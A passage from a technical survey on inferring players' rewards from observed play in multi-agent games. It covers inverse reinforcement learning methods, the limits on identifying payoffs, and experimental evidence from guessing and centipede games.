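where r lists the unknown rewards, B averages them over the players' observed action probabilities, G holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed policies, and I is the identity matrix. The ramp is a case with one state. If merging is worth an unknown M, the earlier equation gives V = (qM − (1 − q)) / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)). The observer knows everything in this formula except M, and V rises in a straight line with M. Values are linear in rewards whenever the policies are known, so the conditions that nobody gains by deviating are linear inequalities, just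 as they are in one-shot games.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Lin and colleagues assume that both players follow minimax policies, which secure the best result against the most damaging opponent. In these games, a pair of minimax policies is also a Nash equilibrium. The observer supplies both policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a prior guess at the rewards. A quadratic program then finds the rewards closest to the guess that satisfy the inequalities.

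One test of the method used two-player soccer with 800 states and policies computed from the true rewards. The players therefore fitted the equilibrium assumption exactly, but the results still depended heavily on the prior. The rewards to recover included each player's chance of scoring from each square. With a prior that only favoured having the ball, the typical error in those chances was 0.45. It fell to 0.07 when the prior also specified that the chance of scoring depends only on where the shooter stands. With information about where the goals were, but without that assumption about the shooter's position, the error was 0.21.

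They then had a program plan from the inferred rewards and play against an opponent that knew the true ones, in games with a different chance of losing the ball in a collision. With the weakest prior, the program lost every game that had a winner, which was worse than a program that moved at random and won 23% of such games. Adding the structural fact raised the program's share to 49.6%, about the same as if it had known the true rewards.

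Some rewards were hard to recover because the players never had reason to act on them. When players seldom lost the ball, they could dribble it into the goal at least 41% of the time from anywhere on the pitch, so they never shot from squares where a shot had a 10% or 30% chance of scoring. Their policies therefore gave little information about what those shots were worth.

Lin and colleagues extended the approach in 2018 to two-player games that need not be zero-sum. The observer now also has to say which of five kinds of play the policies represent:

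- cooperation, in which the players maximize their total reward even at their own expense;
- an adversarial equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which no player is hurt when the other deviates;
- a coordination equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that gives both players the most they could get from any joint action;
- the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward;
- the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward.

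The first three lead to quadratic programs like the one for zero-sum games. The last two are harder because nobody has found linear conditions for an equilibrium to have the highest total of its kind, so Lin and colleagues can require only that the observed policies be an equilibrium. They then use a linear program to find rewards that fit this requirement, make the observed play valuable and leave little to gain from full cooperation. An optional penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states.

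The tests used two small games in which two players walk across a grid to their goals and earn 1 on arrival. The policies came from learning programs trained to reach the assumed equilibrium. The true rewards were between 0 and 1, and the method for Nash equilibria recovered them with no error in either game. A single-agent method had errors of 0.27 and 0.28, and a 2012 method by Reddy and colleagues, which assumes a Nash equilibrium but not that it is the best one, had errors of about 0.10. Lin and colleagues attribute their results partly to the policies being exactly the assumed equilibrium and partly to strong prior information about the rewards. In one game, they also replaced the policies in some of its 72 states with random choice, as if nobody had observed play there. One missing state raised the error from 0 to 0.05, and 15 raised it to 0.12.

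### Learning from demonstrations with a discriminator

Complete policies are rarely available. When positions and speeds are continuous, an observer will never see the same state twice, and so can't estimate a policy by counting the actions taken in each state. The adversarial method of Yu and colleagues needs only recorded demonstrations and a simulator for trying out behaviour. It represents the rewards and policies with neural networks, so it doesn't have to list the states.

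The equilibrium that Yu and colleagues define allows for mistakes. Players take turns to reconsider their actions, and each chooses action aᵢ with probability proportional to exp(λ · rᵢ), where rᵢ is the player's reward given the others' current actions. The larger the precision λ, the more strongly players favour actions with higher rewards. After many turns, the share of time spent on each joint action stabilises, and these shares are the equilibrium. This equilibrium is related to quantal response equilibrium, in which players also make errors but respond to the others' average behaviour.

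For the merge payoffs given earlier and λ = 1, the drivers choose "go and yield" 47% of the time, "wait and hold" 47%, "wait and yield" 6% and "go and hold" 0.1%. Two drivers who chose independently could not produce this pattern. Their actions in the model are correlated, as though a ramp signal had coordinated them. For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues apply the same procedure in every state, working backwards from the last step and adding expected future rewards to the immediate one.

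Ideally, the observer would choose the rewards that make the recorded joint actions most probable, but there is usually no formula for the long-run shares. Yu and colleagues instead multiply each player's probability of acting as they did, given what the others did at that moment. These probabilities are easier to handle, and with unlimited data their product leads to the same rewards as the ideal method would, provided the demonstrators follow a single equilibrium of this kind.

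The working algorithm trains two networks for each player. One is an imitator, whose policy gives action aᵢ probability q(aᵢ | s). The other is part of a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given action came from the demonstrations and not from the imitator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q).

Training the discriminator changes only the network f within D, and the algorithm recovers the reward from f. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the imitators to make their actions harder to distinguish from demonstrations. This is still a loop of solving and comparing, but each pass improves the policies only slightly and never computes a full equilibrium.

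When the imitator is perfect, the discriminator's best output is D = ½, which makes exp(f) equal to q, so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probability. Suppose the through driver holds speed in 88% of the moments when the ramp car waits and yields in the other 12%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13, and their difference of 2 matches the true difference between that driver's payoffs of 2 and 0. In games with many steps, f also reflects expectations about the future. Yu and colleagues split f into a reward estimate and a term that depends only on the states before and after the action, because rewards that differ by such a term can explain the same behaviour.

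Yu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks. Three players had to cover three landmarks, a speaker had to guide a listener to a target, and one player had to reach a target while another tried to keep it away. The demonstrators were programs trained on the true rewards, and each test used 200 episodes of 50 steps. In the landmark task, the demonstrators scored −43.2 on average, imitators trained with the new method scored −47.5, and random policies scored −391. Imitators trained with an earlier method, which also uses discriminators but is not designed to recover rewards, scored −52.8. In the keep-away task, the inferred rewards had correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 with the true ones for the two players, compared with 0.50 and 0.39 for the earlier method. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the true rewards. The method therefore reproduced behaviour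 more accurately than it recovered the rewards, even though the demonstrators had been trained on exactly those rewards.

### Searching for profitable deviations

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* replaces the equilibrium solver with a contest over deviations. For reward parameters θ and observed policies π†, the problem is

min over θ, max over π of Σ [Uᵢ(πᵢ, π†₋ᵢ; θ) − Uᵢ(π†; θ)], summed over players,

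where Uᵢ is player i's expected total reward. This is the total gain that Feik and colleagues minimize in one-shot games, except that a deviation is now a whole policy, so its effects can spread over many later states.

Each player deviates while the others keep to their observed policies, so the maximization consists of separate single-player problems. The algorithm alternates neither side but updates both at once, taking small steps in θ to reduce the gain from deviating and small steps in the deviations to increase it. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* proves that this takes polynomial time under two main conditions. First, the gain from any deviation must be a convex function of θ, which holds when rewards are linear in the parameters. Second, in each player's problem, any policy that no small change can improve must be the best one, which holds in games with finitely many states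 and actions. The guarantee for Markov games is loose, however. Its bound on the number of steps grows with the tenth power of the inverse of the permitted error, so halving that error multiplies the bound by about a thousand.

All this assumes that the observer has the policies π† themselves and a simulator that can calculate how small changes affect the results. If the observer has only samples of play, the algorithm has to find policies as well as rewards, which it does by minimizing a weighted sum of the mismatch between simulated and recorded play and the gain from deviating. This reintroduces the problem of computing an equilibrium, and the algorithm is proven only to reach a point where small adjustments no longer help.

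The tests with known parameters used 500 random examples of each type of one-shot economic game, with exact equilibria as data. In markets whose buyers regard goods as substitutes, the algorithm recovered the buyers' budgets in every example. When it also had to infer their tastes, it recovered the true parameters in only 12% of examples, although the inferred parameters explained the observed behaviour almost perfectly, with a total gain from deviating that averaged just 0.012.

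A further test used real data from the Spanish electricity market, modelled as a Markov game between resellers, who set prices for today and tomorrow, and consumers, who decide how much to buy. The fitted game predicted hourly prices with half the squared error of ARIMA, a standard method for forecasting time series. According to the paper, though, the final training data run to December 2018 and the test data begin in January 2018, so both include that year. Nobody knows the consumers' true rewards, so the test measures how well the model predicts prices, not whether it found what people wanted.

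### Cars, robots and continuous motion

For vehicles and robots, players choose accelerations and steering angles from a continuous range. Inverse dynamic games use this to replace the search for deviations with calculus. If a player's path is the best response to the others' paths, no small change to the player's control at any moment can improve the total reward. The derivative of that total with respect to each control must therefore be zero:

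∂Rᵢ/∂uᵢ(t) = 0 for every moment t,

where Rᵢ is player i's total reward along the path and uᵢ(t) is i's control at time t. The derivative includes the effects of the control on all later positions.

Suppose that a merging car needs a gap of 30 metres and there are only 20. The through driver adds x metres by braking, and the merging driver adds y metres by accelerating. The through driver dislikes both braking and a gap that is too short, with a total cost of

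w · x² + (10 − x − y)².

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives w · x = 10 − x − y. If the film shows that each driver added 4 metres, w is 2/4 = ½. The observer can measure y from the film, so they don't have to solve the game or know what the merging driver wants.

A real trajectory gives one such equation for every control at every moment. The unknowns are usually a few weights on things like comfort, speed and distance from other cars. The observer fixes one weight to set the scale and chooses the rest to make the derivatives as close to zero as possible. If the reward is a weighted sum, this is ordinary least squares. The method takes a set of trajectories and a model of how the vehicles move, and returns a set of weights for each player.

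The calculation is quick but sensitive to measurement errors. If the camera records x as 3.5 metres instead of 4, the estimate of w rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Another method computes the equilibrium paths for each candidate set of weights and chooses the weights whose paths are closest to the recorded ones. This handles noise and missing positions better, but it requires the full loop again. A zero derivative also shows only that no small change would help, so a driver who slips in behind a truck can satisfy the equations even if overtaking it would have been better.

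The observer also has to choose between two kinds of equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player chooses a whole sequence of controls, taking the others' sequences as given. In a feedback equilibrium, players choose policies that react to the current state, so each accounts for how the others will respond. A ramp driver may speed up early to make the through driver brake. An open-loop model can't represent that motive, so an observer who uses one may conclude that the driver likes to accelerate. Tests of these methods often simulate players with known reward weights and the same kind of equilibrium the method assumes, so they don't show how much choosing the wrong kind would affect the results.

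### Treating the others as a fixed environment

The two-step methods that economists use also avoid the need for an equilibrium solver. Hotz and Miller introduced the approach in 1993 for a single decision-maker, and Bajari, Benkard and Levin extended it in 2007 to competing firms.

Hotz and Miller's starting point is that choice frequencies reveal differences in value. If the shocks that the observer cannot see follow the distribution used in logit models, then

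log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = v(s, a) − v(s, b),

where P is how often people choose each action in state s, and v is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. This is the same logarithm that the discriminator converges to. To get from values back to rewards, the observer subtracts the expected future part, and can calculate that from the observed frequencies too.

With several firms, the observer uses the first step to estimate every firm's policy and how the states change. Bajari, Benkard and Levin then simulate many futures in which all firms follow these policies. If profit is a weighted sum of features, such as sales and the cost of new factories, a firm's expected total profit is the same weighted sum of the simulated feature totals. The observer can therefore simulate once and reuse the totals for every candidate set of weights. The observer also simulates what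 would happen if one firm acted differently, for example by investing slightly more, while its rivals kept to their estimated policies. The observer then looks for the weights under which such deviations would raise the deviating firm's expected total profit as little as possible.

Fu and colleagues propose the machine-learning equivalent. Their method trains a network to imitate each player, holds all but one of the imitators fixed, and uses an ordinary single-agent method to infer the remaining player's rewards, repeating this for each player in turn. They prove that the demonstrations are approximately a Nash equilibrium under the learned rewards, even if the game has many other equilibria. They also prove that players who optimize the learned rewards would be close to an equilibrium under the true ones, but only for one-shot games. This is harder to guarantee in a Markov game, where a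 player who changes behaviour also changes the situations that the others face.

Errors in the estimated policies carry over into the inferred rewards. Fu and colleagues show that imitation errors of size c can shift a player's total reward by up to 2·r·N·c / (1 − γ)², where r is the largest possible reward in one step, N is the number of players and γ is the discount factor. With two players, r = 1, γ = 0.9 and an error of one percentage point in each imitated policy, this bound is 4, and the largest possible total is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 400 and the largest possible total is only 100, so the bound is uninformative. These are worst cases, but they show why small errors matter more in long games.

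The method can also lose information about how the players affect one another. Fu and colleagues note that in one-shot games it learns a reward that doesn't vary with the other players' actions. This reward is r̄, the average over the others' behaviour that a single-agent method also finds. Economists avoid this loss by including rivals' actions in the profit function and comparing states in which the rivals behave differently.

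In a test on keep-away, the demonstrators were again programs, trained on the true rewards until they reached an equilibrium. Fu and colleagues measured how much either player could still gain by deviating from the learned behaviour. The gain was 0.07 for their method, 0.03 for an adversarial method that solves the whole game, 0.01 for the demonstrators and 41 for random play. Direct imitation, which infers no rewards, also scored 0.03. Fu and colleagues regard the three learning methods as roughly equal, but the player trying to reach the target earned −6.5 under theirs and about −3.9 under the other two. They did not compare the learned rewards with the true ones, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

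### Using play from before an equilibrium

All these methods treat the demonstrations as play that has settled down. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) instead use the actions of players who are still learning how to respond to a hidden rule that turns joint actions into payoffs. They aim to recover that rule, which could be a platform's bonus scheme or a city's congestion charge.

They assume that each player i keeps a score for every action and updates the scores after each round:

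new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · payoff that the action would have earned against what the others just did.

Players then choose actions with higher scores more often. For any candidate payoff rule, the observer can calculate these scores and, from them, the probability of each player's next action. The method adjusts the rule, which can be a neural network, to make the recorded sequence of actions as probable as possible.

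Players who are still learning try actions that they later abandon. Two drivers who have settled on "go and yield" may have tried all four combinations first. An and Du tested the method on simulated learners in games whose state does not change, including road tolls, subsidies for public goods and games with a hundred participants. It reliably recovered the payoff differences that the data could determine. The observer has to know how people learn instead of assuming an equilibrium.

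## What the data cannot settle even if everyone is rational

Even if every player follows an equilibrium perfectly, and the observer knows this and has unlimited recordings, many different rewards would explain the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward that gives every outcome the same payoff, which a selection rule can exclude. Other false rewards are harder to exclude because they look like plausible descriptions of what somebody wants.

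### Rewards that cancel over time

In a game played over time, the observer can pick any number h(s) for each state s and add

h(s) − γ · E[h(s′)]

to a player's reward, where γ is the discount factor and E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the possible next states, given everyone's actions. No choice changes. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

h(s₀) − γh(s₁) + γh(s₁) − γ²h(s₂) + γ²h(s₂) − …,

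and everything cancels except h(s₀). The player is already in s₀, so no action can affect that amount.

For example, suppose a driver on a two-lane motorway gets a reward of 1 for each second in the fast lane and nothing in the slow lane, loses 2 for each lane change, and has a γ of 0.9. Let h be 10 in the fast lane and 0 in the slow lane. The table lists the reward for each action and the total the driver can expect from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards.

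| | True reward | True total | Shifted reward | Shifted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane, stay | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Fast lane, move to slow | −1 | 5.3 | 9 | 15.3 |
| Slow lane, move to fast | −2 | 7 | −11 | 7 |
| Slow lane, stay | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |

With either set of rewards, staying in the fast lane beats leaving it by 4.7, and moving out of the slow lane beats staying there by 0.7, so the driver behaves identically. Yet under the shifted rewards, the driver receives a reward of 9 for leaving the fast lane and a penalty of 11 for entering it.

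*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that such a shift also leaves the set of equilibria unchanged when there are several players, because it changes each player's total reward by an amount that doesn't depend on anyone's policy. For a single decision-maker, such shifts are essentially the only ambiguity in the reward if the observer knows the choice probabilities, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, according to a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar reviewed in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

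The cancellation depends on how actions change the state. Suppose traffic thickens and an attempt to change lanes succeeds only half the time. With the true rewards, a driver in the slow lane expects about 4.5 from trying to move over, and still tries. With the shifted rewards, trying is worth about −3.6, so the driver would stay put. An observer with film of both kinds of traffic could therefore tell the two sets of rewards apart.

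### Averages over what rivals do

Rivals create an ambiguity even in a single round. Each player still chooses against the others' typical behaviour, so assuming an equilibrium doesn't remove the averaging that causes problems for single-person methods. In the merge, let A again be the ramp driver's gain from going when the other car yields, and C the loss from going when the other car holds speed. If the other car yields three times in four, the mixed equilibrium implies only that C is three times A. The true values are A = 2 and C = 6, but A = 1 and C = 3 would fit equally well, and so would A = C = 0, which describes a driver who doesn't care about merging at all.

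A rival who always does the same thing reveals even less. Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that fit an observed equilibrium. If the equilibrium is in pure actions and the other players keep to theirs, player i's reward must have the form

Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ · E[Vᵢ(s′)] − Aᵢ(s, a),

where Vᵢ can be any function of the state, and Aᵢ is zero for the observed action and zero or more for i's other actions. The terms in Vᵢ are the shift that cancels over time, and Aᵢ requires only that deviating does not pay. When another player departs from the equilibrium, i's reward can be anything.

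Their example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing otherwise. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria. An observer who has seen only the stag equilibrium could infer a payoff of 2 for hunting stag together, 0 for choosing differently and −1 for hunting hare together. With those payoffs, stag is always the better choice, so the hare equilibrium disappears. Other payoffs consistent with the same observation create an equilibrium in which one hunts stag and the other hare.

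An observer can learn more by watching people with the same preferences face different rivals. Suppose unobserved influences make ramp drivers' choices vary, so that the logarithm of the odds of going equals the average gain. On the first road they go half the time, which gives ¾A = ¼C. On a second road, through drivers yield only half the time and ramp drivers go 12% of the time. The log odds there are −2, so ½A − ½C = −2. The two equations give A = 2 and C = 6.

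Assumptions about payoffs can also help the observer infer rewards. In a version of the stag hunt where the hunters make errors, one chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. Freihaut and Ramponi assume that both hunters have the same payoffs and that the observer knows how error-prone each is. Because the hunters face different rivals, their choices give two different equations, and the observer can work out that stag is better by 3 against a stag hunter and hare by 1 against a hare hunter. They also consider zero-sum games in which a player's reward is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the rival's. They conclude that the observer can recover these rewards up to a constant, under conditions like those for a single player. But a merge doesn't have this form, since whether going is good depends on what the other driver does.

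Some recent methods don't require the data to identify a single reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which the data determine the reward. When those conditions fail, it constructs the whole set of rewards that fit the data. *MA-UITD* (2026) aims to infer a representative reward that fits recorded social behaviour, without claiming to recover the true one.

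### How much variation is enough

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how much variation would determine a player's payoffs up to a constant. They assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the unseen shocks, and that the player's payoffs are the same in every setting. If the game has M states, the rivals have B possible combinations of actions, and payoffs can depend on all of these in any way, the observer needs at least two transition laws and

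(MB − 1) / (M − 1)

different rival policies, rounded up. With two states and one rival who has two actions, that means two transition laws and three rival policies.

The second transition law serves the same purpose as the thicker traffic. A subsidy that changes how rivals behave but not the transition law doesn't serve that purpose, because the shift still cancels.

The third rival policy is necessary because a payoff can also go undetected when it could influence choices only through future market conditions. Suppose a firm gets a bonus that does not depend on its own actions. In a strong market the bonus is 4 if the rival is active and 0 if not, and in a weak market it is 2.5 if the rival is active and 0.5 if not. Under one policy the rival is active half the time in strong markets and three-quarters of the time in weak ones, so the bonus averages 2 in both. Under a second policy the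 rival is active a quarter of the time in both, so the bonus averages 1 in both. Under these two policies the bonus gives the firm no reason to steer towards one kind of market, so it cannot be inferred from the firm's choices, even with data from extra transition laws. Under a third policy the rival is active half the time in both, so the bonus averages 2 in strong markets and 1.5 in weak ones, and it starts to affect what the firm does.

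Restricting the payoffs reduces these requirements. Suppose there are five rivals, each either active or inactive, and enough states. The observer needs 33 rival policies if every combination of rivals can have its own effect on the payoff. If the rivals' separate effects add up, 7 policies are enough, and a single transition law can suffice.

But "identified is not the same as measured", as Liu and Lin put it. A rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three settings meets the requirement of three policies, although those policies are almost the same. Suppose that in the merge, through drivers yield 75% of the time on one road and 74% on the other. Ramp drivers then go 48% of the time on the second road. If the observer records 47%, the estimate of C rises from 6 to 9. If through drivers on the second road yielded half the time instead, the same one-point error would raise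 the estimate only to about 6.3.

Liu and Lin prove that no choice of settings avoids this problem. If the differences between rival policies are ten times smaller, measuring the effect of one rival's action takes roughly 100 times as much data, and measuring an effect that depends on two rivals jointly takes about 10,000 times as much. In their model, rivals act independently in each state, so small changes in two rivals' behaviour reveal a joint effect only through the product of those changes. Rare actions also increase the amount of data needed. In the sampling bound that Freihaut and Ramponi prove for players who make errors, halving the probability of the rarest action multiplies the number of samples by 16.

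Liu and Lin applied their analysis to American Airlines' decisions about which routes to fly between the 40 largest US cities from 2016 to 2019, with Southwest as the rival. The data cover 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, leaving few cases without it for comparison. To find differences in Southwest's behaviour, they divided the data into six groups by period and distance. They could then identify 42 of 48 independent combinations of payoffs, including some that depended on Southwest.

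Even the most favourable combination that depended on Southwest had a 95% confidence interval 52.7 logit units wide. A logit unit is a change of one in the logarithm of the odds. American's observed behaviour spanned 8.9 logit units, roughly the distance between a 1% and a 99% chance of flying a route. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. A model in which American's payoffs did not depend on Southwest also fitted the data. Liu and Lin present this as a check on what such data can measure, not as an estimate of Southwest's effect.

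### Data from several equilibria

An observer who pools film from two towns with different driving conventions can greatly underestimate how bad a crash is for the drivers. An observer can make a similar mistake with firms, even when the model fits the data perfectly.

Suppose that two firms consider entering each of many markets. Each firm, independently of the other, could profit even against a rival in 20% of markets, only without a rival in 60%, and never in the other 20%. In 36% of markets, then, both firms could profit only alone. These markets have two equilibria in pure actions, one with each firm as the sole entrant, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. If firm 1 always gets in first, it is alone in 64% of all markets and firm 2 is alone in 28%. An observer who assumes that a coin toss decides between the two equilibria can still match every frequency by concluding that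 firm 1 could profit against a rival in about 35% of markets and firm 2 in only 11%, even though the true figure is 20% for both.

*Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) lists three responses: assume that all the data came from one equilibrium, estimate a probability distribution over the equilibria, or find bounds on the payoffs that hold whichever equilibrium the players chose. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces the use of bounds to a 2003 paper by Tamer and later work with Ciliberto. In the example, an observer who assumes nothing about the selection rule would expect firm 1 to be alone in 28% to 64% of markets, so could not reject the true payoffs. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) also treats the selection rule as unknown. Bounds are less precise than a single estimate, but they don't depend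 on a guess about who enters first.

Ignoring multiple equilibria can lead to a misspecified model, but *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2013) points out that they can sometimes make payoffs easier to identify. If players have independent private information and follow a single equilibrium, their actions should be uncorrelated once the observer accounts for the state. *Identification of games* (2019) describes how de Paula and Tang interpret a correlation as evidence of several equilibria, and use it to infer whether one player's action makes the same action more or less attractive to another. Their approach assumes that the players share no information that the observer lacks. If two firms both saw news about demand that the observer missed, they could enter together without a second equilibrium.

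Observers can also test whether it is safe to pool data from separate markets. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016) do this for dynamic games by comparing behaviour across markets. In simulations, their test based on the time markets spend in each state detected differences well, even with few markets and short records.

### Private reward or concern for others

The through driver who slows down may care about the other driver or may just prefer an easier drive. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write a player's reward as

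Rᵢ = rᵢ + wᵢ · (average of the other players' private rewards),

where rᵢ is the player's own private reward and wᵢ is the weight that the player gives to others. A weight of zero means pure self-interest, and a negative weight means that the player likes to see others do badly.

Suppose that yielding lowers a through driver's own payoff by 1 and raises the merging driver's by 2. An altruistic through driver with w = 1 gains −1 + 2 = 1 by yielding. A selfish driver who gets a private benefit of 1 from slowing down has the same incentive, so an observer who sees each of them meet only this merging driver cannot tell them apart. If a merging driver in a greater hurry would benefit by 4, the altruist would gain 3 by yielding and the selfish driver still only 1, so the altruist would yield more often.

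Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this for players who make errors. If the observer sees every player in two sufficiently different groups, the data determine each player's altruism exactly and their private rewards up to a constant. With only one group, private rewards remain ambiguous even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is, because some shifts in those rewards cancel over time. They assume that players know one another's private rewards and that each player is equally altruistic towards all the others. Checking whether two groups are different enough is also hard in practice.

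They tested this on simulated three-player games with 512 states, scaling the errors so that random guessing scores 1. Their best method had an error in the altruism weights of 0.024 with data from four groups, but 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. The adversarial method of Yu and colleagues, which they adapted to this kind of reward, scored 3.3. Having only one group made much less difference to a second method, which assumes exactly the kind of equilibrium that generated the data. Its error was 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four.

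Villin and Dimitrakakis also used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner for a chef in a simulated kitchen. All the chefs in the data were slightly antisocial, but the partner's altruism could be set to any level. When their method learned from three different pairs of chefs, the partner was almost as helpful as one built with the true rewards. When an existing method learned from a single pair, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef worse off, because the partner's behavior was based on a mistaken estimate of what the chef wanted.

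Mistaking altruism for private reward is therefore a more serious error than adding a shift that cancels. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If each player's reward is instead the sum of both players' original rewards, the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate.

### Predicting what happens when the rules change

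An observer can sometimes make reliable predictions without knowing the true reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that this is possible when all the payoffs that fit the data lead to the same prediction. For a single decision-maker, this holds for predictions about a change that adds a known amount to payoffs, such as a fixed tax, but generally not for predictions about a change in the transition law, such as the thicker traffic.

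Economists often deal with the ambiguity by fixing some payoffs in advance, such as by assuming that a firm recovers nothing when it leaves a market. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that this assumption can reverse the predicted effect of a subsidy for entering. They instead calculate the range of predictions that fit the data under weaker assumptions. They applied this method to an earlier study in which subsidizing export revenue gave the best return and subsidizing the cost of starting to export gave the worst. The ranking held under some weaker assumptions, but subsidies for starting to export could turn out best if the amount firms recover on leaving can vary with market conditions.

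When rivals respond to one another, even predictions about the effect of a known added cost can be unreliable. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, simulated two firms that decide in each period whether to be active. With the true payoffs, a firm earns 1.2 per period if it alone is active and loses 1.2 if both are, and entering costs 0.2. They also constructed alternative payoffs that are zero unless both firms are active. Both sets of payoffs explain the original equilibrium exactly. The table shows the probability that a firm enters when neither was active before, and how that probability changes if entry costs rise by 0.25.

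| | True payoffs | Alternative payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| After, if the rival behaves as before | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| After, in the new equilibrium | 63.4% | 51.6% |

With the true payoffs, the higher cost makes firms more likely to enter an empty market, because the first firm in is now better protected from competition. The alternative payoffs give no reward for being alone, so an observer who used them would wrongly predict that entry falls.

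The two predictions do not come from different equilibria of one game. The higher entry cost changes the rival's behaviour, which changes the probabilities of the future states that a firm's own actions lead to. For each firm, the higher cost therefore also acts as a change in the transition law. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that the same problem affects practically every relevant prediction about changed rules in dynamic games, but they demonstrate it only for this one.

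## Where people depart from equilibrium, and where they do not

Experimenters set the payoffs in their own games, so they can work out the equilibrium and compare it with what people do. People often depart from it, for different reasons. Some may be choosing the best response to false expectations about the other players, while others may turn down money because they value something else more.

### Wrong beliefs about the others

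In a number-guessing contest, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. If the highest number were above zero, the target would be below it, so whoever chose that number would do better to go lower.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the contest with 166 people in groups of 15 to 18. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. The target was half the average in three groups, two-thirds in four, and four-thirds in three. With the two lower targets, nobody chose zero in the first round and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average first-round choice was 27 when the target was half and 37 when it was two-thirds.

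Most of these choices weren't careless. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, and so to average 50, should choose about 33 when the target is two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to reason that way should choose about 22. Nearly half of the choices were close to one of these two numbers (or to 25 or 12.5 when the target was half the average), and at most 10% reflected three or more steps of this reasoning. When the target was two-thirds of the average, the best choice was about 25, so a player who chose the equilibrium number, zero, would have lost to many others. Only about one choice in ten was above 67, the highest that two-thirds of the average could be. The equilibrium prediction failed mainly because it assumes that players have correct beliefs about each other.

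Players chose lower numbers over the four rounds. In one group with a target of half, the median choice went from 30 to 10, then 3.3, then 0.57. With a target of two-thirds the decline was slower, and the groups' medians were still between 3 and 10 in the last round. The players did not seem to be reasoning more deeply, since the most common choice stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average. Nagel found that 73% of the adjustments fit a simpler rule, in which players who had gone too far below the previous average went less far next time and those who had not gone far enough went further, so a group can approach an equilibrium that none of its members has worked out.

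### Looking ahead

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, tested a version with two pots of money, one four times the size of the other. On each turn, a player can take the larger pot and leave the smaller one to the opponent, or pass, which doubles both pots and gives the opponent the same choice. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994) explains the reasoning for a four-move game that starts with 40 cents and 10 cents. At the last move, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so should take. The first player can foresee this and should take at the third move. The same argument applies to each earlier move, so the first player should take the 40 cents at once.

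In equilibrium, the first player in a centipede game takes the money immediately. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, this happened in only 7% of games with four moves, 1% of those with six, and 15% when the stakes were higher. Only one of the 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity.

*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) tested whether people keep going in the centipede game because they can't think four moves ahead. The subjects were 206 players at two chess tournaments. In the six-move game they played, the pots started at $4 and $1 and could grow to $256 and $64. Just 3.9% of the first players stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. The same people also played a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to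 10, then 20, and so on, whatever the opponent does or believes. Nearly 60% of the chess players found this solution, which requires reasoning back ten moves. None of those who played the race perfectly stopped at the first move of the centipede game.

A selfish player who can reason through to the end of the game may have good reason to pass. In the chess players' game, the first player gets $4 by taking. Passing yields $2 if the opponent then takes, but lets the first player take $16 if the opponent also passes. So passing is better whenever the chance that the opponent will pass is above one in seven. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, most people passed at their first opportunity.

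Players' expectations of their opponents may also explain a conflicting result. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found that 69% of chess players, and every grandmaster, ended the game immediately. In their laboratory experiment, students reached the equilibrium outcome ten times as often against chess players as against other students. Levitt and colleagues also tested chess players, in a study designed to favor equilibrium play, and got almost the opposite result, so it would be unwise to treat either result as typical of experts.

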